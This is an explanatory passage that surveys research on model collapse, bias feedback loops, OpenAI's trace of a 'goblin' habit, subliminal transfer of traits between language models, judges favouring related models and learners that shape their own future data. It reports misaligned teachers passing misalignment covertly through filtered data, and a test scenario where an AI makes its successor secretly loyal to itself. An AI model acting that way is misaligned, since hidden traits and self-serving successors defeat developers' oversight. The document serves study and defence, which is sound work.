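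King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) says that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases". According to the preprint, however, the benefit depends on the details of the model and the outside data. Regularisation, which favours certain parameter values during training, prevents collapse in the preprint's Ising example but not in its Poisson one. King's College London also reports that the team found similar evidence in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and hopes to test larger networks.

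### What each result assumes

These studies differ in how much real data they keep, how they select synthetic data, and whether the developer has to know which data are real.

| Study | Real data in each round | Selection of model output | Need to identify real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | None, or 10% of the original | A likely continuation of every passage | Only when keeping the 10% |
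| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | All of the original | A random sample, unfiltered | No, because they keep everything |
| Jangjoo and colleagues | None, or at least one example | A random sample, unfiltered | Yes, for the outside examples |

In practice, developers probably come closer to accumulating training data than to replacing it. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, examined published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi model families. They concluded that developers reuse old data, add newly collected web pages, and train on a limited selection from the total. One selection can miss a rare phrase, but a later one can still include it because the old data is kept.

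However, this conclusion is based on older models, because reports published after 2023 rarely specify the training data. An archive also has no human examples of words or events that are newer than the archive. Developers have to collect recent text for those, and much of it will probably show signs of AI writing, judging by Pew Research Center's figures.

Selection could reduce the problem if people post only a model's most useful answers, or worsen it if a filter removes unusual wording as if it were a mistake. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human filtering for later work. In *Learning by Surprise*, Gezici and Giannotti (2026) tested a rule that favours documents a model predicts poorly. They report that it consistently reduced collapse across several datasets and language model families, without anyone having to identify which documents AI had written.

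### Bias that grows without collapse

A model can become more biased over several generations while still writing fluently and varying its answers. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photographs of female healthcare workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, where nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A model that always picks the more likely label calls them all nurses. If photographs with its labels are then added until the dataset doubles in size, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67 to 83 per cent.

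A model that behaves like a sampler would label two-thirds of the pictures "nurse" and one-third "doctor" at random, which keeps the share at 67 per cent. But it would be right only 56 per cent of the time, while a model that always answers "nurse" would be right 67 per cent of the time. A developer who chooses the more accurate model therefore gets the one that distorts the next dataset.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far such a bias can grow. Suppose a model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ (delta), and that each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model. The model's bias then never exceeds the original human bias by more than

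δ(m + k)/m.

To derive the limit, let B be the training data's excess bias once that bias has stopped growing. The model's excess bias is at most B + δ. Only k of every m + k new examples come from the model, so B is at most k(B + δ)/(m + k). Solving for B gives B ≤ kδ/m, and adding δ gives the limit on the model's excess bias.

With δ at 2 percentage points, the excess stays below 2.5 points if people label 80 per cent of the new examples, but it could reach 10 points if they label only 20 per cent. Without new human labels, the excess has no limit. The proof assumes that only the labels change and that people keep taking the same kinds of photographs.

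In the paper's experiments, bias was stable in a simple image-labelling task. Gender bias grew quickly when a model had to identify who was doing what in a picture, a task in which δ was large from the start. When language models continued toxic prompts, toxicity and repetition increased. Beam search was much less stable than random sampling in this task, which supports the suspicion that it contributed to the collapse that Shumailov and colleagues observed.

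Some models that always give their top answer still behave as if they were sampling. This can happen when a network fits every training example exactly, presumably because it gives a new picture the label of the most similar memorised picture. To get this effect, Taori and Hashimoto deliberately overfitted a language model to its training data, which made beam search considerably more stable.

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) connect bias with early collapse in *Fairness Feedback Loops*. They warn that a model's overall performance may appear to improve while it gets worse on data about minorities, which makes this decline hard to notice.

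A recent experiment shows this happening. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a language model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. In each round that followed, the model received the opening of each biography, wrote the rest, and trained on the results. After every round, the researchers asked it to choose between two professions for people in biographies it hadn't seen. They also gave it MMLU, a general knowledge test. To measure the gender gap, they took the difference between how often the model correctly identified each profession for men and for women, and squared it. The gender gap score is the average of these squares, so a higher score means a larger gap.

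| Latest training data | Perplexity | Correct professions | Gender gap score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies | 16.1 | 80.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| Own output, round 1 | 13.6 | 80.8% | 15.8 | 42.0% |
| Own output, round 4 | 11.5 | 81.9% | 20.4 | 33.8% |
| Own output, round 5 | 10.6 | 77.4% | 19.4 | 32.1% |

In round 4, the model identified more professions correctly than it had after training on human text, but its gender gap score was more than 50 per cent higher. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness declines before the usual measures show serious damage. The round 1 results support this, because the gap had already grown while the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had hardly changed. By round 4, however, the MMLU score had dropped by 8 points, so an evaluator using that test would have known something was wrong.

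The improving perplexity is misleading because the researchers measured it on each round's own training data, which may have become easier to predict. In the original collapse experiment, perplexity got worse over the generations because Shumailov and colleagues measured it on the original human text.

The gender gap score can also be misleading, because it can fall while the model gets worse overall. In another version of the experiment, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. The gap score rose to 18.8 in the second round, then fell to 13.5 by the fifth, almost back to where it started. Over the same five rounds, the share of correct professions dropped from 80 to 72 per cent.

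### Models that train on one another's outputs

Most studies of collapse follow one model and its successors, but the web contains text from many companies' models. Vu and colleagues therefore studied a loop with several developers. Each developer has private data, and all share a public dataset. After every round, the models generate new text that becomes public, and each developer trains on a mix of its original data and the public text from all the models.

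In a simplified version, two companies estimate the same quantity. From their real data, company A estimates 10 and company B estimates 20. In each later round, half of each company's training data is its original data, and the other half comes equally from the two models. Company A's estimate moves to 12.5 and company B's to 17.5, and they stay there. If the true value is 15, both companies have halved their error. But if 10 was right for company A's customers, its model has become worse for them. Without the original data in later rounds, both estimates would be 15.

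Vu and colleagues found two effects in their theory and in experiments with language models. A model can learn concepts that its own training data lacked, because another company's private data influenced the published text. But models can also come to perform more alike on shared tasks.

Testing each model separately can miss that similarity. Suppose three models each answer 10 per cent of questions wrongly. All three will be wrong on only 1 question in 1,000 if their mistakes are independent, but on 1 in 10 if they make the same mistakes. In the second case, someone who uses one model to check another has much less protection than they would expect from the individual scores. To measure this, an evaluator has to give several companies' models the same test and compare which questions they get wrong.

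### What to measure in each generation

An average score can rise while a model gets worse at rare cases. Suppose a test has 950 questions about common topics and 50 about rare ones. A new model's accuracy rises from 80 to 82 per cent on the common topics and falls from 60 to 30 per cent on the rare ones. Its overall score rises from 79.0 to 79.4 per cent.

An evaluator therefore needs separate measurements of rare cases, diversity and errors for different groups of people, all using the same human-written material for every generation of the model. For rare cases, the evaluator can sort test questions by how often their subject appears in the original data and report accuracy at each level of rarity. If a model still produces a phrase in 1 of every 1,000 texts, the evaluator would need about 3,000 outputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator with access to the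 model's probabilities can check the phrase's probability directly, which takes less computation.

Diversity needs more than one measurement. Proskurina and colleagues measured how varied the vocabulary of the generated biographies was and how far their meanings, taken together, were from those of the human ones. When the model wrote from three examples, its vocabulary could be about as varied as a person's, but the texts were further in meaning from the human biographies than its continuations were. A model that writes nonsense in many different words could also score well on vocabulary.

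When comparing groups of people, the evaluator should report each group's error rate as well as the gap between them. Otherwise, a model that gets worse for everyone could appear to have become fairer.

A control model that trains repeatedly on human data alone is also necessary, because retraining itself can change a model. Proskurina and colleagues included such a control. They found that training on the human biographies raised the gender gap score from 10.3 to 13.2 before the model saw any synthetic text. A company that compared its latest model only with the original would mistakenly attribute all of the change to AI-written data.

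### Evidence from deployed models

These experiments used small models and deliberately created the feedback loop, so they don't show how much commercial products have been affected. Gulf News' *As AI learns from AI, experts warn of model collapse* reports that technology writers noticed AI search tools returning figures only loosely similar to those in the financial filings they were supposed to summarise. A tool could make such errors without any change in training, for instance by retrieving the wrong page or misreading a filing.

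An outsider could give the same prompts to successive versions of a commercial model and measure whether the answers became less varied, but a decline in variety wouldn't establish that AI-written training data caused it. Developers also train models towards answers that people prefer, which can make answers less varied even if the original training data contained no AI-written text. To separate the two causes, the outsider would need to know what was in each version's training data, or have the developer train a comparison model without the AI-written text.

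## Tracing a habit from one language model to the next

A developer has training records that outsiders lack, so it can sometimes trace a model's habit to its source. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a search. Several of the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and nobody at the company knew why.

### The goblin investigation

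In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. The check covered "goblin" and "gremlin" only because a safety researcher had come across both words and asked to include them. Since the release, "goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52 per cent more common. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

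Mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" added an instruction to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

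This doesn't show that training caused the habit. People who choose Nerdy may ask more questions about fantasy games, and the instruction also invites whimsical language. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers the model gave to the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without. Differences between users can't explain that result, because the tasks were the same.

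The reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers without it. OpenAI tracked answers with and without the instruction during training and found that creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if Nerdy answers went from 10 mentions per 1,000 to 20, other answers might have gone from 0.2 to 0.4. The company concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour.

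OpenAI describes how a feedback loop could then strengthen the habit. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention a creature. The model produces more such answers, developers reuse some of its answers as fine-tuning examples, and the next round of training makes the creatures even more likely to appear. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and frogs, though most mentions of frogs were justified.

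OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy option after its release, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

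### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "Goblin" became more common after GPT-5.1 | Counts in ChatGPT's answers | Measured |
| Nerdy responses contained most of the goblins | 66.7% of mentions in 2.5% of responses | Measured |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Higher scores in 76.2% of audited datasets | Measured |
| The reward made the model use them more | The scores, and the increase during training | Inferred |
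| The habit spread from Nerdy to other answers | Similar proportional increases in both | Inferred |
| Reused answers strengthened the habit in later training | Creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data | Inferred |

The inference about the reward is strong, because reinforcement learning is designed to make highly rated answers more common. The inference about spreading is weaker, because another reward that favoured creatures in every kind of answer could also have raised both rates by the same proportion. However, OpenAI says the Nerdy reward stood out immediately in its audit.

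The last inference matters most for indirect influence, and it has the least support. GPT-5.5 could have picked up the habit from an earlier model's answers in its fine-tuning data, or from the faulty reward if that was still part of its training. OpenAI could tell which by fine-tuning the same model with and without the creature examples, but it doesn't report such a test. It also doesn't report how many datasets it audited or how much higher the scores were. All of the evidence comes from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis without its logs.

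### When the data show no sign of the trait

OpenAI could search for "goblin" because the habit was a word. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can also pick up a teacher model's trait from data whose content is unrelated to that trait, which they call subliminal learning. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

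The main experiment works as follows:

1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384.
3. A filter discards any answer that isn't a list of numbers in a strict format.
4. The researchers fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.

They then ask the student about its favourite animal in many different ways. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release about the paper, reports that with GPT-4.1, students mentioned their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite. This control is necessary because fine-tuning on lists of numbers might change what a model says about animals even if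 the teacher has no favourite.

Cloud and colleagues also tried a misaligned teacher, meaning one that gives harmful answers its developers wouldn't want. The student still became misaligned, even though they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its training data. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning for maths problems, and the researchers kept only correct answers whose reasoning looked harmless. The student of the misaligned teacher again gave misaligned answers, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

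The filters probably didn't miss a clue to the hidden trait. The researchers asked language models to find the trait in the data and read many examples themselves, but neither method reliably found it. Changing the student gave better evidence. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model, but not one based on Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the numbers had contained a clue about owls that any model could interpret, the Qwen student should have picked it up too.

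A company can't tell from product names whether two models share a base. Traits passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI developed both from the same partly trained model. The *Nature* paper therefore gives the condition for this transfer as "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

Cloud and colleagues said in an online discussion of the paper that they had failed to transmit wealth-seeking behaviour, and that a student trained on owl numbers might also start to like other birds. A reader who repeated the owl experiment with GPT-4.1 nano found that the student was also somewhat more likely to name the owl as its least favourite animal, doing so about 1 per cent of the time, so it may have learned partly to produce the word "owl" and not only to prefer owls. The misaligned students are harder to explain this way, because no single word makes an answer harmful.

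### Why numbers can carry a preference

A model uses the same weights, the values that training adjusts, to answer questions on every subject. Changing its answers about owls can therefore slightly change the lists of numbers it writes, and training another model to imitate those lists can partly recreate the change in answers about owls.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Its output on number tasks is a + b, and its liking for owls is b. The teacher and the student both start with a and b at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises its b to 1, which also raises its output on number tasks to 1. The student then trains only to match that output. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Because a and b affect the output equally, both rise to 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's liking for owls,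 although its training involved only numbers. In a different base model, liking for owls might depend on a third weight, c, which the same training would leave at 0.

Cloud and colleagues prove a general version for a single small training step. Let Δ (delta) be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher, and let J record how strongly each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, one step moves its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η (eta) is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

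Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore can't move away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on.

But the overlap can be zero, or too small to matter. If the output on number tasks depended only on a, the student in the example would learn nothing about owls. The proof also assumes that the student sees the teacher's exact outputs, but the students in the language experiments saw lists sampled from the teacher's probabilities and then filtered. In the same online discussion, a reader objected that no one would have expected such large effects from the theorem. Cloud and colleagues agreed that they wouldn't have predicted their results from it, but argued that ruling out movement away from the teacher is still informative. They also found the effect in a small network for reading handwritten digits, where a student learned to classify digits without training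 on any pictures of digits or on the teacher's classifications.

### Replications and disagreements

Later experiments suggest that subliminal learning depends heavily on how a developer trains the student. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the rank determines how many weights are added. Each student trained on 10,000 lists of numbers and then answered 50 questions 100 times each. In Qwen2.5, a liking for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64, while a liking for dolphins didn't transfer at all. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights.

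It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before a conversation. These are the results for one student whose teacher loved wolves, trained at rank 32 with Qwen's usual prompt:

| System prompt during the test | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| Qwen's usual prompt, as in training | 50.4% |
| A prompt calling the model ChatGPT | 19.9% |
| No prompt | 12.9% |

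Before training, the rate was 8.9 per cent. An auditor who tested the student without a system prompt could easily conclude that nothing had transferred.

Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile artefact of LoRA. That description fits their experiments, but it may not apply to the strongest results, which Cloud and colleagues got from GPT models they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. It is therefore unclear how much risk a large developer faces when it trains all of a model's weights.

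As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate values, and researchers can often change its behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to them. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction to love an animal works much like adding such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one. Almost nothing transferred when they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers used to train the student. The trait did transfer when they dropped the instruction and added only the vector.

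This explains why some traits don't transfer. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs to an untrained Qwen model never made it name those animals, and students didn't pick up those preferences. This also explains why the base models have to match, since a vector's side effects on unrelated text differ between models. But the explanation is incomplete, because undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half of the effect in Qwen, not all of it.

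Blank and colleagues agree with Nief and colleagues that training all the weights prevents subliminal learning in open models. They disagree about Meta's Llama 3.1, in which only Blank and colleagues found the effect. Differences in training settings could explain this, since the effect is so sensitive to them.

Subliminal learning usually takes tens of thousands of examples. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) traced this to random noise in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. Suppose that a love of cats raises the teacher's chance of writing a 7 from 10 to 11 per cent. Someone who can see the teacher's probabilities can read off the difference immediately, but someone who sees only the digits needs about 3,600 of them before random variation falls to half a percentage point. In the experiment, students trained on the full probabilities recovered the teacher's steering vector almost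 exactly from a few hundred lists, while students trained on the written numbers fell well short even with tens of thousands of lists.

Chen and colleagues trained only a steering vector, so the amount of data needed may differ for a whole model. But their result suggests that a small dataset isn't necessarily safe. A company that trains a student model on its own model's probabilities could transfer a trait with far less data than one that trains on text.

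### Preventing the transfer

The simplest precaution is to use a teacher with a different base model from the student's, which blocked the transfer in Cloud and colleagues' experiments. This wouldn't stop a visible habit, such as using the word "goblin", because any student can copy it.

Other methods change the training. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect depends on the few places in the text where the teacher and the student would have written different things, and that leaving those places out of the training eliminated it. Another method adds the teacher's instruction to the student's training examples. Both methods require a developer to know the trait in advance, but a developer who suspects a hidden trait usually doesn't know what it is.

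*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need this knowledge. The teacher generates several datasets on different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. A hidden trait should change every copy by about the same amount, while the skills for each task should change them by different amounts. For each direction, the method divides the average change by its variance across the copies, which favours the most consistent changes.

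For example, suppose four copies move by 1.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait and by 2, 6, 10 and 14 in the direction of a skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 8 for the skill, so a simple average would mostly show the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 20, so dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.4 for the skill. The developer can then exaggerate the change in the trait's direction, see how the model behaves, and remove the change if it is unwanted.

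Egan and colleagues report that the method recovered animal preferences in Qwen2.5 and suppressed them with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. They acknowledge that it always returns a direction, even when no trait exists. It also assumes that the trait transfers evenly and plays no part in the tasks. They argue that an unevenly transferred trait is mostly harmless because the student won't show it reliably. This seems too optimistic for a trait that matters only in one setting. If a teacher cheats on programming tests, both assumptions could fail, because the tendency might transfer mainly through programming data and would also help the student pass the tests.

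Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the weight changes a dataset would cause correlate with the steering vector of the teacher that wrote it. They suggest that developers might eventually use this to screen data for suspected traits before training. They also found that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. This suggests that the signal doesn't depend on the meaning of the text.

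### Judges that favour related models

A teacher model's style can also influence later decisions when a language model judges other models' answers. In preference leakage, the judge overrates a student model because the student's training data came from the judge or a related model.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate student models on each model's answers, then had the three original models judge the students against each other. If GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student in 60 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4o, but only 40 per cent of those judged by Gemini, its average win rate is 50 per cent. Its win rate under its own teacher is 20 per cent higher than that average. The preference leakage score is the average of this percentage difference for the two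 students.

With students based on Mistral-7B, a small model from the French company Mistral, the score was 23.6 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini. It fell as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the data | Score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
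| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, but this doesn't show that they were fair judges. The score compares each judge with the other, so a preference they share cancels out. If both judges gave GPT-4o's student 70 per cent of the wins when it deserved 50, the score would still be zero.

The judges could barely recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it has a conflict of interest wouldn't help. But the students had evidently picked up recognisable styles, because a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. When another model rewrote the answers to remove those styles, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini dropped from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. Leakage increased with the share of the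 student's training data that came from the related model, and the researchers found no safe threshold.

Preference leakage can hide a habit from the people trying to trace it. A company that uses the teacher model to judge the student model may mistake their shared style for an improvement. If it also uses the judge's scores to choose the next training examples, the style will become more common in the next model.

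### Text about AI as training data

A language model trained on descriptions of how AI systems behave may imitate that behaviour as well as learn the facts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They varied only the text about AI. One model received ordinary web text, and another received the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two received ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Existing language models wrote those documents, so the experiment directly tests whether one model's output can change another's behaviour.

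The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between two actions. In one situation, an AI designing its successor could make the new system loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first group of questions but not those in the second.

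| Training text | Covered by the documents | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations they didn't cover. The negative documents had a small effect, limited to the situations they covered, so the model trained on them may have learned only how the AI was supposed to act in those situations. The second row supports the idea that ordinary web text about AI makes models worse. But the filter removed more than 9 per cent of the documents, including neutral discussion of AI, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of negative stories.

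Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When told in a system prompt to give helpful and harmless answers, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on positive documents. Surprisingly, the model trained on negative documents now chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. A developer therefore can't predict a finished model's behaviour just from how its early training data portrayed AI.

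The questions are also much simpler than real work, and choosing an action in a written answer differs from carrying it out. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so the researchers couldn't repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

A model's descriptions of itself can have a similar effect. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which made it broadly misaligned, and collected its answers to questions about itself. Training the original GPT-4.1 on those answers made it misaligned as well. Training it on its own self-descriptions had no similar effect. Because both models had the same base, the misalignment could have spread through the content of the answers, subliminal learning or both. Training a student with a different base on the same answers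 would help distinguish between these explanations.

### The steps of a trace and where they fail

Counting how often a trait appears in successive models' answers to the same prompts shows whether there is a habit to explain. Rare habits require many answers. If "goblin" appeared in 1 of every 10,000 answers from one model and the rate rose by 175 per cent in the next, the expected counts in 10,000 answers from each would be about one and three, a difference that could easily be chance. In a million answers from each, they would be about 100 and 275. OpenAI has that many answers, but most outsiders don't. Counting can't reveal a trait that nobody has thought to measure, and OpenAI might have missed the goblins in November if one researcher hadn't asked about them.

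To localise the habit, the tracer breaks the count down by model version, user setting, system prompt and type of task. This breakdown led OpenAI to the Nerdy personality. It works best early, while the habit is still concentrated near its source. GPT-5.5 had no Nerdy option after release, so someone who began with that model could not have found a group of users with that setting. Localising can also fail if the tests leave out the context in which the habit appears, as would happen if the wolf student were tested without its usual prompt.

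The best evidence that a source caused a habit comes from training two copies of the same model, one with the source and one without, and keeping everything else the same. The copy trained without the source needs comparable data in its place, such as the lists from the teacher with no favourite animal. Cost is the main obstacle for large models. A small model is cheaper, but a negative result from it may not apply to the large one, since subliminal learning can appear or disappear with a change in training method. The comparison also tests only suspected sources, and if two sources can each produce the habit, removing one may change very little.

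Searching the training data can show how the habit got there and which examples the developer could remove. This worked for the habit of mentioning goblins, although someone still had to separate unwanted references to creatures from legitimate mentions of frogs. Finding matching examples doesn't prove that they caused the habit, so a comparison is still necessary. Statistical methods that estimate how much each example contributed can narrow the search. But searching for owls won't find the source of a preference for owls that was passed on through lists of numbers. The tracer then has to know which model wrote the lists and which base model it came from, and can't learn either by reading the numbers.

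## Testing whether a system gains by changing its own future data

A trace can show that a system's outputs changed its later data, but not whether training rewarded the change. In the urn model of predictive policing, patrols became concentrated in one district even though the program was not rewarded for sending them there. Training may reward such a change in a recommender built to keep people on a site for months, because the recommender can score higher by making its users easier to please. When training rewards a change in the data, a more capable learner will probably cause more of it, perhaps in a way the developer did not anticipate.

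### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise a system's measured performance. They call a present incentive revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually shows the behaviour.

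Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how well it predicts clicks, and sports fans are easier to predict than other readers. This creates an incentive to drive the other readers away. If training corrects only the error on the current click, the incentive stays hidden, because that error doesn't depend on who visits tomorrow. But if the site trains twenty recommenders and keeps the ones that are most accurate after a month, the selection reveals the incentive, because it tends to keep recommenders that happened to lose the hard-to-predict readers. The recommenders it keeps may still not learn to drive readers away, for instance because it is too hard to learn which articles do so.

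A company that sees no bad behaviour can't easily tell whether its training method hides the incentive for that behaviour or its system is too weak to pursue it. Changing the training method could expose a hidden incentive, while a larger model alone might start pursuing one that was too hard for a smaller model. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

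### A prediction task and a repeated game

In the prediction task, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But whenever the guess for y₂ is above 0.5, the next y₁ is exactly 0, so a bad guess now makes the next round easier.

If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, guessing 0 for each gives an average loss of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. Guessing 0 for y₁ and just over 0.5 for y₂ gives about 0 + 1.25 = 1.25. The second strategy increases the current round's loss by about 0.25 and reduces the next round's loss by 1. The learner fails the test to the extent that its guesses for y₂ exceed 0.5.

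The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns ½ more in the current round and 1 less in the next. The learner is set to count only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation is the undesired behaviour here, because the learner gives up reward now to improve its own later situation. The learner fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

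Simple learners that adjusted themselves after each step passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but learners in large populations now often failed. Krueger and colleagues report the failure rates only in charts, which show more failures with more frequent selection and with larger populations. Larger populations are more likely to contain an unusual learner worth copying.

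The outer loop can reveal the incentive because it evaluates learners over a longer period than their own training does. But learners failed even when selection followed every step. In the repeated game, a learner that switches from cooperating to defecting earns ½ once and −½ in every later round, while a steady cooperator earns 0. Selection based on one round will therefore usually favour cooperators, because learners tend to repeat their previous move.

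The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. The version of Q-learning tested keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action. Most of the learner's defections happen during spells of defecting, when they earn −½, and most of its cooperation happens during spells of cooperating, when it earns 0. In 10 of 30 runs, the two averages stayed almost equal and the learner mostly cooperated. This required a contrived start, in which the researchers fixed the initial state and gave the learner an artificial memory of defecting after a defection. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

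These are toy settings, so a failure shows that a training method can reveal this kind of incentive, but not how large the effect would be in a product.

### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing someone an article always increased that type of user's interest in the topic, and users who were shown topics they liked visited more often. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. In some runs, an outer loop compared 20 recommenders every ten steps and copied the most accurate ones.

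With this selection, accuracy improved faster, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The audience typically consisted of a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

Greater accuracy could explain some of this without any incentive, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they already like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those trained with selection caused larger changes when accuracy was above 60 per cent and smaller changes when it was below, which suggests that only fairly accurate recommenders could exploit the effect. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can increase drift, not that real readers change in this way. The results also depended on the mix of user types changing faster than each type's interests.

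### Moving learners between environments

Context swapping is an attempt to hide the incentive again. Developers train several learners in parallel copies of the environment and move each learner to another copy after every step. A learner that makes its environment easier then leaves the benefit to the next one. For example, suppose one learner always cooperates in the repeated game and another always defects:

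| Arrangement | Cooperator's reward per round | Defector's reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Each stays in its own copy | 0 | −½ |
| The two swap every round | −1 | ½ |

Selection favours the cooperator if the learners stay where they are and the defector if they swap places. In both simple tests, swapping reduced failures to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and it prevented all the Q-learning failures. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

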